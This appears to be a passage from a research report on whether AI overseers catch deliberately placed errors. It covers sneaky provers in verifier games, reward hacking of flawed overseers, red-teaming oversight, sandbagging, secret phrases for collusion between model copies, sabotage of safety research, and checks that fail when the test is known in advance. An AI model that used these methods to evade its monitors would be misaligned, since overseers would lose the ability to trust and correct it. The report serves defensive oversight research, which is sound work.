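The flaws also became subtler. In a first-round solution, the prover adds 45 and 90 to get 110, then makes several more mistakes. In a later round, it calculates how much two flatmates each owe for paint to cover 1,150 square feet, at 400 square feet per gallon. Its only error is to calculate 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which raises the paint needed from three gallons to four and each flatmate's share from $75 to $100.

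The researchers measured the change by having GPT-4 rate small portions of each solution. The average rating rose over the rounds, but the lowest rating in each solution stayed very low, so GPT-4 could still detect a flaw somewhere. Another high-scoring solution from the late rounds still made an obvious error, giving November 11 days.

When the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training was unstable and the provers wrote poor, hard-to-follow solutions. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it, although they can't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause. If they are right, using a copy of a model to check its work risks missing placed errors as well as the shared honest mistakes described earlier.

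### Attackers from outside the game

A verifier might learn to resist only the prover it trained with. The two roles also shared one model, so training for the helpful role may have held the sneaky one back. To test this, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers with three different rewards:

- The first attacker used the reward from the original game.
- The second earned the verifier's score for a wrong solution and a fixed low amount for a correct one.
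- The third earned the verifier's score whether the solution was right or wrong, much as in ordinary training for approval.

The first two succeeded if at least 95% of their solutions were wrong and those solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third succeeded if its accuracy fell below 20%.

Verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted all three attacks after the first round, up to the limit of 8,000 training steps. Those with a thousandth remained exploitable by the first and third attackers until round 4. These results are evidence that the gain carries over to new attackers, since the verifiers had never trained on these attackers' solutions. But the attackers were the same kind of model working on the same kind of problem, and a longer attack might have succeeded. Kirchner and colleagues call their tests far from complete, and note that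 a decade of work defending image-recognition models against attack has had limited success.

They also tried training verifiers only on solutions from provers that were rewarded with the verifier's score and had no assigned role, so these verifiers learned from what this report calls selected errors. The verifiers generally took longer to exploit again in the same way, but only sometimes became more robust to attackers trained to be wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that an overseer trained against selected errors will also resist placed ones.

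### What people noticed

Kirchner and colleagues hoped that solutions a small verifier could check would also be easier for people to check. In their main study, 75 people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. They judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over the rounds, until they did about as well as on the original model's solutions. When the researchers instead trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately.

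The evidence on sneaky solutions is weaker. It comes from an earlier pilot in which ten people had a minute to judge each solution. They judged most solutions correctly at first, but became less accurate over the rounds. The researchers call the pilot potentially flawed because participants saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice would have made people better at the later rounds, hiding part of the true decline, but fatigue could have caused some or all of the decline observed.

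If the decline is real, errors that a model learned to get past a small verifier were also harder for people to catch, which suggests that people and the verifier miss some of the same kinds of errors. Because the studies used different participants and time limits, they can't show how much worse people are at catching sneaky errors than honest ones.

### The cost in accuracy

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the solve rates at about 60% and 80%, respectively.

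They address this by splitting the work between two models. A *solver* learns only to get the right answer. A *translator* rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it, and is rewarded for keeping the solver's answer. A sneaky translator receives the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it, and learns to write convincing solutions with wrong answers.

In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver alone got 57.0% of test problems right, and the solver and translator together got 56.9%. Their version of the original game got 22.3%. Splitting the work barely reduced accuracy, but the size of the improvement over the original game is uncertain. The models were small and old (Llama-2-7B for the solver and translator, Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier), and Kim and Lee say the original game may have done badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing its solution.

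The verifier also trains on honest mistakes. When the solver is wrong, as it is on 43% of problems, the faithful translator has to present the wrong answer, and the verifier learns to reject it. Kim and Lee don't report separately how many of these mistakes the verifier catches. As in the original game, the sneaky translator needed more training in the second round than in the first, but they did not test the verifier against new attackers or have people judge the solutions.

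### Does training on placed errors help with honest ones?

Kirchner and colleagues came closest to testing their verifiers on honest mistakes when they used the helpful prover's own wrong solutions. For each problem, they mixed equal numbers of the prover's correct and wrong solutions and checked whether the verifier scored a correct one highest. Verifiers from later rounds did so more often. But each verifier judged solutions from its own round, so the helpful prover's clearer writing may explain part of the gain. The prover had also learned to convince the verifier, so its mistakes weren't purely honest. The researchers did not report one verifier's catch rates on honest and sneaky errors side by side.

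The gain may not carry over to honest errors if sneaky solutions have a recognisable style. A verifier could then learn to reject that style without checking the arithmetic, so it would do well on placed errors and poorly on honest ones, which lack the style. Kirchner and colleagues tested for this by training a very small classifier to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. The classifier was almost perfect by the end of the first round (an AUROC close to 1) but did little better than guessing in the last. When they used the second attacker's kind of reward for both roles throughout the game, the styles stayed easy to tell apart and the verifiers did not steadily become more robust.

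In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) tested the effect on ordinary mistakes more directly. They trained a verifier to judge each step of a solution separately. A second model altered correct steps in solutions to mathematics problems. It received a reward of 1 if the altered step was wrong and the verifier accepted it, 0 if the verifier caught the error, and −1 if the step was still correct. Half of the verifier's training examples were correct steps, and half were wrong steps from current and earlier versions of the second model. Both models had 8 billion parameters.

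The researchers then used the verifier to guide four other models that were trying to solve problems correctly, with up to five attempts at each step. Juneja and colleagues report that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher with this verifier than with the best verifier trained another way. A plain average of their published benchmark scores gives a smaller gain of about 2.3 points. On a separate set of solution steps, the verifier also agreed best with human labels and caught the largest share of errors.

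There is some evidence that training on placed errors modestly improves the detection of honest ones. But the verifier often accepted solutions that used a theorem where its conditions didn't hold, such as a test for alternating series applied to a series whose terms didn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the model altering the steps rarely managed to produce such errors, so the verifier had little chance to learn them. CriticGPT had a similar weakness with errors that were rare among the bugs contractors inserted. Juneja and colleagues did not test their verifier against a newly trained attacker.

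Their results also suggest that the attacker's ability matters. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter attacker with a 13-billion-parameter model raised the solvers' accuracy more than making the same change to the verifier. The researchers think a larger attacker exposes the verifier to a wider range of errors. But the larger model came from an older generation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

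### Errors aimed at one overseer

Errors that get past one overseer may be obvious to another. In *Hide and Seek with LLMs*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2025) used three methods to train the same small model to write wrong mathematical solutions. The first rewarded it only for being wrong. The second, based on Kirchner and colleagues' method, also rewarded it for a high score from an existing reward model. The third rewarded it for evading a diagnosing model that trained alongside it. Five models then tried to diagnose and correct the errors. On average, they failed on 27% of the errors from the first method, 39% from the second and 56% from the third.

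In 95% of the solutions from the second method, the reasoning contained an obvious mistake or clue. According to Zou and colleagues, the reward model tended to give higher scores to solutions that stated their own error or started correctly and then went wrong. The training had exploited this tendency, which did little to fool the other models. The comparison doesn't test the full prover-verifier game, because Kirchner and colleagues retrained their verifier on the errors from each round.

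The diagnosing model did become more useful. When the five models used its diagnoses instead of their own, they corrected 66% to 70% of the errors, up from 36% to 53%. But it could see the right answer while it worked, which an overseer usually can't. Zou and colleagues also tested it on errors from its own training partner, so the result doesn't show whether it would help with honest mistakes or errors from new attackers. A model may also find a mistake but fail to fix it, so the correction rates don't show how many errors the models missed.

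*Algorithmic Oversight for Deceptive Reasoning* (Taga, Li and colleagues, 2024) also studied deliberate errors in mathematical reasoning. It found that such errors could deceive even strong models, and that detection improved noticeably with more structured instructions, further training and partial access to the model that wrote the solution. It also introduced ProbShift, a method that uses the probabilities a model assigns to each word fragment in its text. Taga and colleagues claim in one abstract that ProbShift can outperform GPT-3.5, but in a second abstract they claim this only for ProbShift combined with a language-model overseer.

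Neither abstract claims that these gains extend to honest mistakes or to attackers that adapt to the defence. A method based on probabilities may work less well on honest mistakes, because a model may assign the highest probability to a number that is wrong by mistake, whereas it might have assigned a low probability to a deliberately wrong number had it been trying to answer correctly.

### Changing the overseer's flaws and the incentive

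*Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* (2025) deliberately built weak spots into the overseer, whereas the researchers in the mathematical experiments didn't know them in advance. It used a simplified version of the word game CodeNames. A model sees six good words and four bad ones and gives a one-word clue. A fixed program then guesses words, from most to least similar to the clue, until it picks a bad one. The true score is the number of good words it guesses.

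The overseer is a short program that predicts this score, and its prediction is the reward in training. A "negligent" overseer ignores two of the four bad words. A "biased" one considers all four but halves the similarity of two of them to the clue. To encourage the clue-giver to exploit the overseer, the researchers also rewarded clues that the flawed overseer rated more highly than a flawless one would. They could set the strength of this extra reward to anything from zero upwards.

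Some overseers had help from the clue-giver, which listed its target words, so they only had to judge whether the guesser would pick them all. Others also had help from a second model, which criticised the clue by naming bad words that the guesser would pick first. The table compares no incentive with an incentive of strength 0.75.

| Overseer | True score, without → with incentive | Overseer's accuracy, without → with incentive |
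|---|---|---|
| Negligent, no help | 2.78 → 1.73 | 43% → 25% |
| Negligent, list of target words | 2.70 → 2.35 | 71% → 67% |
| Negligent, list and critiques | 2.95 → 2.87 | 91% → 91% |
| Biased, no help | 2.69 → 1.46 | 41% → 22% |
| Biased, list of target words | 2.76 → 2.38 | 71% → 65% |
| Biased, list and critiques | 2.60 → 2.40 | 72% → 65% |

With a flawless overseer and no help, the model reached a true score of 3.29. With the negligent overseer and no help, the incentive cut the true score by more than a third, but the overseer's estimate fell only from 4.22 to 4.00, so a developer who watched only that estimate would hardly have noticed the change.

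Critiques from a second model protected the negligent overseer by pointing out the bad words that the overseer ignored. They helped the biased overseer less, because it still misjudged how similar those words were to the clue. Help therefore has to address the overseer's particular flaw. This was easy here because the researchers had programmed the flaws themselves, but a human reviewer's weaknesses are harder to list in advance.

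The incentive didn't always make the overseer less accurate. A "lazy" overseer ignored two of the good words and so tended to underestimate the score. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 66% with the incentive, because the clue-giver's true score fell closer to the overseer's low estimate.

The table shows how much an incentive to exploit the overseer adds to approval training. None of these figures compares errors selected to evade the overseer with honest mistakes, because even without the incentive, the clue-giver trained on a flawed overseer's approval, which already selected for errors the overseer missed. Measuring that difference would also require having the flawed overseer judge clues from a model trained under a flawless one.

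The researchers also tried sampling clues at random and choosing the one with the highest reward, instead of training a model. Against the negligent overseer with critiques, the true score stayed at 3.07 with or without the incentive. When the overseer had only the list of target words, the incentive cut the true score from 2.16 to 1.09, a much larger drop than the trained model had caused. A developer who had tested only the trained model would have greatly overestimated the protection the list gave.

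## Can developers measure the catch rate on hidden errors before they depend on it?

The researchers who built the word game could measure their overseer's mistakes because they had programmed its flaws themselves. A developer who relies on real reviewers sees only the errors they catch. If the reviewers report 46 bugs in a month, they may have caught 92% of 50 bugs or 10% of 460, and the list of reported bugs could look the same in both cases. Studying the reported bugs doesn't help much, because the bugs that got through may be of a different kind. The developer needs some information about the errors the reviewers missed.

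### Comparing two reviewers

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. This method, capture-recapture, also works for bugs. Suppose two reviewers independently read the same code. Reviewer A finds 40 bugs, reviewer B finds 30, and 24 bugs are on both lists. B has found 24 of A's 40 bugs, or 60%. If B also catches 60% of all the bugs in the code, then B's 30 bugs imply a total of 50:

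estimated total = (A's bugs × B's bugs) / shared bugs = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together the reviewers have found 46 different bugs, so the estimate implies that they missed four and that their joint catch rate is 92%.

Suppose the code also contains 20 bugs in places where neither reviewer looks, such as the handling of symbolic links. None of the three counts changes, so the estimate stays at 50. But there are actually 70 bugs, and the reviewers have missed 24 of them, so their joint catch rate is 66%. The usual standard error for this estimate is about three bugs, so the developer would also be wrongly confident that the total is well below 70.

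The method assumes that the bugs A finds are no easier or harder for B than the rest. Let a(e) and b(e) be the two reviewers' chances of catching bug e. With many bugs, the estimate comes out close to

true total × (mean of a × mean of b) / (mean of a × b)

If the same bugs are hard for both reviewers, their findings overlap more than they would by chance, and the estimate of total bugs is too low. If the reviewers specialise in different kinds of bug, their findings overlap less and the estimate is too high. For example, if they had found only 12 bugs in common, the estimate would have been 100.

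A third reviewer can expose the problem. Suppose reviewer C has a 50% chance of catching any bug, including those that involve symbolic links. C would find about 35 of the 70 bugs, 20 of them also on A's list, so comparing A with C gives an estimate of 40 × 35 / 20, or 70. The developer could see from the difference between the two estimates, 50 and 70, that A and B miss the same kind of bug. But this requires a reviewer who can catch what the others miss. The panel of nine models that all failed on the same 51 items suggests that adding more reviewers of the same kind may not provide one.

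### Adding known bugs

Developers can also insert artificial bugs and count how many the reviewers find, which software engineers call error seeding. Suppose the developer inserts 25 bugs and the reviewers find 23, or 92%. If the reviewers catch natural bugs at the same rate, the 46 natural bugs they found imply a total of 50. But if they also missed 20 other bugs in the handling of symbolic links, and the developer inserted none there, the estimate would again stay at 50.

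If the developer had thought of symbolic links and inserted 10 more bugs of that kind, the reviewers would have found 23 of 35. The estimate would then be 46 × 35 / 23, or 70. Seeding can therefore reveal a blind spot that all the reviewers share, but only if the developer thinks of it. The estimate is exactly right here only because the inserted bugs are split between the two places in the same proportion as the natural ones. A developer can't know this proportion in advance for bugs that a model has placed.

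Software engineers have studied how well artificial bugs represent real ones, mostly to evaluate automated tests. They typically use *mutants*, copies of a program with one small mechanical change, such as a deleted statement or a different comparison sign. *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared 230,000 mutants with 357 faults that programmers had found and fixed in five Java programs. For each fault, the study took a set of tests that missed it and added the test that exposes it. If the fault resembles some mutant, the new test should also detect a mutant that the other tests missed.

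This happened for 73% of the faults. Just and colleagues examined the remaining 95 by hand and concluded that better rules for making mutants could cover 32 of them. They found no suitable rule for the other 63, which were about one in six of all the faults. In 37 of those 63, the programmer had used the wrong algorithm, and no small change to a correct program resembles that mistake.

Even the 73% is partly due to new tests often running more of the program and so detecting more mutants of every kind. When the new test ran no additional code, it detected further mutants in 59% of cases, and only about two on average. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* (2023) used a stricter standard, based on how many tests fail and why. Fewer than 10% of its 32,002 mutants were strongly linked to any of 144 real faults, and only about half of the faults had a strongly linked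 mutant. A developer who seeds random mechanical changes would therefore mostly test reviewers on bugs that don't closely match any real ones.

The bias depends on who makes the artificial bugs. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants were similar to real faults, but that faults inserted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. Wang and Chen (2024), in *A Comprehensive Study on Large Language Models for Mutation Testing*, compared mutants written by language models with 851 real bugs. By their measure of real-bug detection, the models' mutants scored 76%, compared with 44% for mutants made by fixed rules. But more of the models' mutants failed to compile, duplicated one another or left the program's behaviour unchanged. Mutants of this last kind aren't bugs, so a developer who counted them as bugs would underestimate the catch rate.

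Those studies concern automated tests, but the same problem affects reviewers that read code. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to judge hardware designs written in Verilog. For 42 designs, the models judged a correct version, a version with a real bug made by a code-writing model, and a version with a mechanically inserted bug. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct versions about equally often in both conditions, so a difference in general suspicion doesn't explain the gap. Mahmud suggests that an inserted bug changes one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code that the model generated to look right.

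The catch rate was high in both conditions, but a developer who tested only on inserted bugs would have expected about a third as many misses as actually occurred. The missed bugs were honest mistakes, and a model that selected its bugs to evade the overseer could have widened the gap.

Mahmud's test set also shows how faulty ground truth can distort the result. It originally included six supposedly buggy designs that worked correctly and failed their tests only because of how the simulator behaved. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers appeared to miss, and they made reviewers seem to have a blind spot for bugs from one code-writing model. When Mahmud removed them, nine of the 12 reviewers missed none of that model's bugs.

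### Training a model to get past the overseer

Testing an overseer on imitations of a model's honest mistakes, even perfect ones, measures only the catch rate on honest mistakes. To learn how well the overseer catches errors that a model might choose in order to evade it, developers need a *red team*, a group of people or models assigned to make the oversight fail by searching for errors it misses.

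In 2023, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed using the developer's own model as the red team. The developer trains a copy of the model to produce bad outputs that the overseer approves, and confirms they are bad by some means the overseer doesn't have. The sneaky prover in the arithmetic experiments is an example, because the researchers had the right answers and the verifier did not.

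Shlegeris and Greenblatt call an oversight process *locally adequate* if it can identify a particular model's harmful actions in a particular use, when the model knows they are harmful. This last condition excludes honest mistakes. The result applies only to that model and that use, so Shlegeris would repeat the test in each new deployment rather than guess how the model will behave there.

The simplest version starts from a sandwiching experiment, in which experts can supply a true score for each output. The model's reward becomes

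R = α × overseer's score − (1 − α) × true score

With α = 1, this is ordinary training for approval. Lowering α trains the model to give up some approval in order to make its work worse. Plotting the two scores for several values of α shows how bad the work can become before the overseer's score reveals it.

Suppose that after ordinary training, reviewers approve between 88% and 92% of the model's programs, and 80% of the programs are correct. By lowering α, the red team produces one version that gets 90% of its programs approved although only 55% are correct, and another that gets 70% approved although only 20% are correct. Reviewers would notice the drop to 70% approval, but 90% is within the usual range, so they can't rule out a model whose programs are wrong 45% of the time. They reject only 10 of every 100 programs from the version with 90% approval, so they catch at most 10 of its 45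 wrong ones, or 22%.

A reader commenting on *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, the word-game study, suggests a variation for detecting deliberate deception. It would reward the model for making the true score as low as possible while keeping the overseer's score above a fixed minimum. This is closer to the case of a model whose goal is to do harm and which only needs to pass the check.

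Sandwiching on its own tests whether a model trained with the overseer's help does good work. A model can do well because it has no tendency to exploit the overseer, even if the overseer would have missed most of its errors. The red-team version tests the overseer more directly, but it doesn't account for training that makes a model less inclined to cheat. Sandwiching can detect that effect, so Shlegeris and Greenblatt recommend using both.

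### Four ways to know that an output is bad

All of this requires a task where the developer knows more than the overseer. Shlegeris and Greenblatt describe four ways to arrange this.

The developer can pay for a more thorough check of a small sample. If reviewers normally spend ten minutes on each program, specialists might spend two days on each one in the sample. This works only if the specialists don't share the reviewers' blind spots.

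Another approach is to give the bad action a visible consequence. The red team might have to write code that passes review and then deletes a particular file on a server that the model isn't supposed to reach. If the file disappears, developers know the review failed, even if nobody has found the bug. For the file function in the earlier examples, the red team could try to retrieve a marked file from outside "/safedir".

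The developer can also withhold information from the overseer. Suppose mathematicians plan to supervise a model's work in a subfield that nobody understands well yet. To find out whether they would notice bad advice, the developer picks an established subfield, asks mathematicians who know little about it to supervise the model, and has experts in that subfield grade the result. Similarly, for political forecasts, the developer can choose a past situation and show the overseer only what people knew at the time. But a language model may have read about what happened next, which is a reason to use projects finished after its training data ends, as Bowkis and colleagues suggest.

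The last approach doesn't require developers to know the correct answer. The red team trains two copies of a model to satisfy the overseer while badly contradicting each other. If the overseer approves both answers, at least one of them must be bad. Developers learn less if the red team fails to produce such a pair, because the overseer may be pushing both copies towards the same wrong answer.

### When models help the overseer

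Testing becomes harder when other models assist the overseer, as in debate or AI-assisted code review, because the assistants might cooperate with the model they are supposed to check. The red team has to look for a set of models that work together to get bad outputs approved while each appears to do its own job about as well as usual. Shlegeris and Greenblatt found a counterexample to every formal version of this test they tried. They considered most of the counterexamples unrealistic and thought common sense might be enough to judge whether a red team had found a real problem.

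### Is the stand-in as hard to hide as the real failure?

The file-deletion test is informative only if a model could get away with deleting the file in the same circumstances where it could get away with the harm the developer fears. Shlegeris and Greenblatt argue that this is plausible when both actions share the same difficult step. To delete the file or weaken the server's security, a model must first gain the ability to run commands on the server. The two actions differ only in the commands it runs afterwards.

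But the red team's stand-in aim may be harder or easier to hide than a model's real aim. If reviewers notice the deletion command itself, the red team will fail even though a model with a less conspicuous aim would succeed. If the real aim requires many errors and the stand-in requires only one, the test will make hiding look easier than it is.

A stand-in can also remove the model's freedom to choose which kind of error to make. In the example with five kinds of bug, a test built around visible security faults would give a catch rate of 50%, but a model that could also use the less visible kind would be caught only 5% of the time. The red team should have several acceptable targets, not just one file to delete.

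Reviewers may also read more carefully than usual if they know that a red team is at work. A developer could mix the test outputs into normal work without announcing them, but would then need a way to stop the bad code before anyone uses it.

Visible consequences reveal drastic acts more reliably than poor advice. It is obvious when code deletes a file, but less obvious when a safety researcher draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment. Developers also have to imagine what a deceptive model might try before they can build a stand-in for it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think devising a deception is much easier than carrying it out, so people may be able to anticipate what models somewhat more capable than themselves would try. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect this advantage to disappear eventually.

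### Did the attack fail because the overseer is good?

If a red team can't get anything past the overseer, either the overseer has no serious weakness or the red team wasn't good enough to find one. Researchers who study image classifiers have struggled with this ambiguity for years. An attacker can often make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against such changes and tested them with attacks that failed, but stronger attacks later succeeded.

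Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a way to test the attack. They keep most of the defended classifier as it is but retrain its last layer so that, for each test image, at least one permitted change is certain to produce the wrong answer. They then run the original attack on the modified classifier. If the attack often misses this known weakness, its failure against the real classifier is poor evidence that that classifier is secure.

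Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to published evaluations of 13 defences, all of which later proved to have used an inadequate attack. Eleven of the 13 failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences. For the other two, Zimmermann and colleagues found and corrected the flaw in the original attack. One of these attacks had found the planted weakness only 4% of the time, and correcting it reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack from the published 60% to 1%. For the other defence, accuracy fell from 99% to less than 12%.

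A failed red-team attack is better evidence that a reviewer has no serious blind spot when the red team is good at finding blind spots. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the reviewer has one. If the red team finds planted blind spots 90% of the time, and real ones are just as easy to find, a failed attack lowers that probability to 9% (0.05 / 0.55). If the red team finds planted ones only 4% of the time, a failed attack lowers it only to 49%.

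Passing the test doesn't prove that an attack is strong enough, since two of the 13 inadequate evaluations passed. In one, the attack worked, but the researchers used it incorrectly on the real classifier. In the other, the planted weaknesses were so easy to find that random changes to the image found them more than 75% of the time.

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend planting a weakness that is as hard to find as possible, then making it easier to find until the attack almost always succeeds. The attack should also do much better than random changes. A good attack may fail this test if the planted weakness is harder to find than the real ones. Four improved attacks still fell short on the test, although they broke the real defences.

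A developer could adapt this idea by telling a copy of a reviewing model to ignore symbolic links, then checking whether the red team finds the gap. With human reviewers, the developer could take away a tool they normally use. Neither change guarantees that the planted gap is as hard to find as a natural one, so trying several gaps of varying difficulty would be worthwhile.

The word-game study shows how a red team can miss a real weakness. When the overseer had the clue-giver's list of target words but ignored one of the four bad words, the researchers couldn't produce a visible drop in performance. To get one, they had to make the overseer ignore two bad words and strengthen the incentive to exploit this. The overseer was flawed in both cases, but the researchers knew that only because they had built the flaw in. They add that longer training might have produced larger effects.

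### A model that doesn't try

A model used as a red team might also fail on purpose. It could avoid the overseer's real weaknesses during the test so that the developer wouldn't fix them and the model could exploit them later. Researchers call this deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*.

Training makes sandbagging difficult because it reinforces any successful attack the model produces, but it can't reinforce something the model never does. Shlegeris and Greenblatt give the example of a secret phrase that copies of the model would recognise as a signal to act together. A model that never produces the phrase in training is never rewarded for it, so the developer won't learn that the phrase exists. Shlegeris and Greenblatt expect developers to be able to bring out a model's abilities in most important settings, except where successes are extremely rare. They offer this as an intuition,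 without arguing for it, and say that others they have discussed it with consider sandbagging a bigger obstacle.

It may be enough for a developer to estimate how well the model would do if it tried the attack, for example by extrapolating from smaller models, without seeing the attack succeed. This is easier, but it reintroduces some of the guesswork the test was meant to avoid.

Planted weaknesses don't solve the problem either. They can show that a red team is too weak, but a model that recognised a planted weakness could exploit it and keep quiet about the real ones. Human red teams avoid this difficulty if their members want the test to succeed, but they may lack the ability or patience of the model the developer is worried about.

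### Tests since the proposal

Looking back on the proposal, Shlegeris wrote that the subject was very important but that there was still little empirical research on it. He named one partial exception, a study of models trained to hide an ability unless the user supplies a password.

The word-game study of 2025 tried the proposal directly and found the pattern the test looks for, in which the work becomes much worse and the overseer hardly notices. A moderate incentive cut the true score by about 0.65 points and the overseer's score by about 0.05 when the study searched for clues at random and the unaided overseer ignored only one bad word.

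However, the game is very different from code review or research, and its rules made critiques unusually reliable. A reader noted in a comment on the study that the strongest possible critique always named the bad word that determined the score. In real work, a critic can raise a convincing objection to something that is correct.

The exercise that Bowkis and colleagues proposed in May 2026, in which an agent hides errors in research papers, would be more realistic. It would record which errors escape, how serious they are and which review methods work best. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) have since run a similar exercise with a human expert in place of the agent. The expert answered each of ten new AI safety questions honestly, then repeated the work while trying to reach a false conclusion. These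 attempts produced 12 sabotaged projects with 33 deliberate flaws.

Twenty-five auditors judged one project at a time, knowing that each had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They had 90 minutes, a full record of the work and two AI-written audits, and they could run further experiments. Their AUROC was 0.59 (95% interval 0.37 to 0.77), where 0.5 is guessing. To catch 82% of the sabotaged projects, they would also have had to flag 73% of the honest ones.

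The human auditors did no better at finding the specific flaws. In 155 opportunities to identify one, they fully succeeded 27 times (17%) and partly succeeded 14 times (9%). Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not even partly identified by any of them. The best AI auditor on this measure, Claude Fable 5.1, fully identified 32% of the flaws without running any experiments. Its advantage over the human auditors could be due to chance, but another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fully identified two flaws that no human had noticed.

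In one of the projects, capture-recapture could have badly misled a developer. Four of the five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, and the fifth partly identified it. If two auditors had each found only that flaw, the method would have estimated a total of one flaw (1 × 1 / 1). The project contained six, including two other major flaws that none of the five auditors found.

The results come from one expert saboteur, who knew the honest result before starting on the false one. A model sabotaging research might not have that advantage. But the expert usually had to sabotage every question, and Shenoy and colleagues found suggestive evidence that auditors identify even fewer flaws when the saboteur can choose which projects to attack. The auditors also examined projects separately, so the study doesn't test whether they would notice an error in how someone had combined the results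 of many papers.

The study also doesn't provide a catch rate for honest mistakes to compare with the 17%. The researchers told auditors to disregard reasonable errors that didn't change a project's main conclusion, and they listed only the deliberate flaws. A direct comparison would require the same auditors to review a mix of sabotaged projects and projects that reached a false conclusion by accident. Experts would need to have established why the accidental ones went wrong.

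## Which checks work regardless of who chose the error?

Some checks have a guarantee that covers every possible error, so a developer who uses them doesn't need to know where the errors come from. If a check catches each error with a probability of at least 99%, its catch rate can't fall below 99%, whichever errors reach it. Computer scientists call this property *soundness*. A sound check rejects any wrong answer, whoever produced it, except with a small stated probability.

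### Testing a matrix product with a random vector

Suppose a model multiplies two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, A and B, and reports the product C. Recomputing the product in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a test that takes about three million. The developer draws a random vector r of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is the true product, A(Br) equals Cr, so any difference between them shows that C is wrong.

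A small example shows how an error can slip through. Suppose a model multiplies A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the model reports 51 instead of 50.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | caught |
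| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | caught |

Two of the four possible vectors expose the error, and for any wrong product, at least half of the possible vectors do. To see why, suppose the entry in row i and column j is wrong. Fix every element of r except the jth. Switching that element from 0 to 1 changes the gap between A(Br) and Cr in row i by the size of the error. The gap can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, so the test detects the error with probability at least one half. After 20 tests with fresh random vectors, the probability of missing a wrong product is at most 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. This bound holds however many entries are wrong and whether the errors are accidental or deliberate.

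The guarantee disappears if the model has the vector before it reports the product. If r will be (1, 1), the model can report the second row as (44, 49), and the two errors cancel. Having all 20 vectors in advance would also let it evade the check in the large case, because one row has 1,000 entries to adjust and only 20 equations to satisfy. A developer who used the same 20 vectors throughout training would give the model a fixed test to learn, like the weak test suites that always accept the same wrong program.

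Spot checks offer much less protection. Suppose the developer instead picks 1,000 of the million entries at random and recomputes them, which takes a million multiplications. If a hardware fault has damaged a random 1% of the entries, the spot checks miss all of the damage about once in 23,000 times (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). If a model has falsified a single entry, they catch it 0.1% of the time. Because the sample is random, the location of the error doesn't affect the chance of detection, but the model can reduce that chance by falsifying only one entry. A single round of Freivalds' test takes three times as many multiplications as the spot checks and catches that one error at least half the time.

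### Errors on a noisy line

Communication engineers have long distinguished between random and chosen errors. A sender adds redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits flip on the way. The *rate* is the number of message bits per bit sent. If each bit flips at random with probability p, the best achievable rate is

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

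An adversary who sees the transmission and chooses which bits to flip does more damage than random noise that flips the same number, at least if the receiver must always recover exactly one message.

| Share of bits flipped | Best rate, random flips | Best rate, chosen flips |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.531 | at most 0.469 |
| 25% | 0.189 | 0 |

Suppose two possible transmissions of 1,000 bits differ in 200 places. An adversary allowed 100 flips can put them all in those 200 places, which leaves the received string halfway between the two. If 100 bits flip at random, only about 20 of them fall in those places. The received string differs from the one sent in 100 places and from the other in about 260, so the receiver can easily tell which one was sent. To withstand an adversary who flips 10% of the bits, any two transmissions have to differ in more than 20% of their places, which leaves room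 for fewer messages. At 25%, they would have to differ in more than half, and too few strings differ that much from one another to carry messages at any positive rate. Nobody knows the highest rate possible at 10%, and the best general construction guarantees only about 0.278 message bits per transmitted bit.

A secret shared by the sender and receiver can remove the adversary's advantage, as Lipton showed in *A new approach to information theory* (1994). The sender encodes the message for random errors, shuffles the bits into a secret order and then flips a secret random selection of them, so the transmission looks like noise. The adversary can still flip 10% of the bits but can't tell which part of the encoded message each bit belongs to. When the receiver reverses the sender's steps, the adversary's flips land in random places, and a rate of 0.531 is possible again. If the adversary has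 limited computing power, the two sides can generate all the randomness from a short key.

The shared secret is sometimes unnecessary if the adversary is limited. Lipton's *strong codes for weak channels* (2010) describes a later result by Venkatesan Guruswami and Adam Smith for adversaries with very little memory. Their method can send messages at the same rate as is possible with random errors, but the receiver gets a short list of candidates that very probably includes the message, rather than the message alone.

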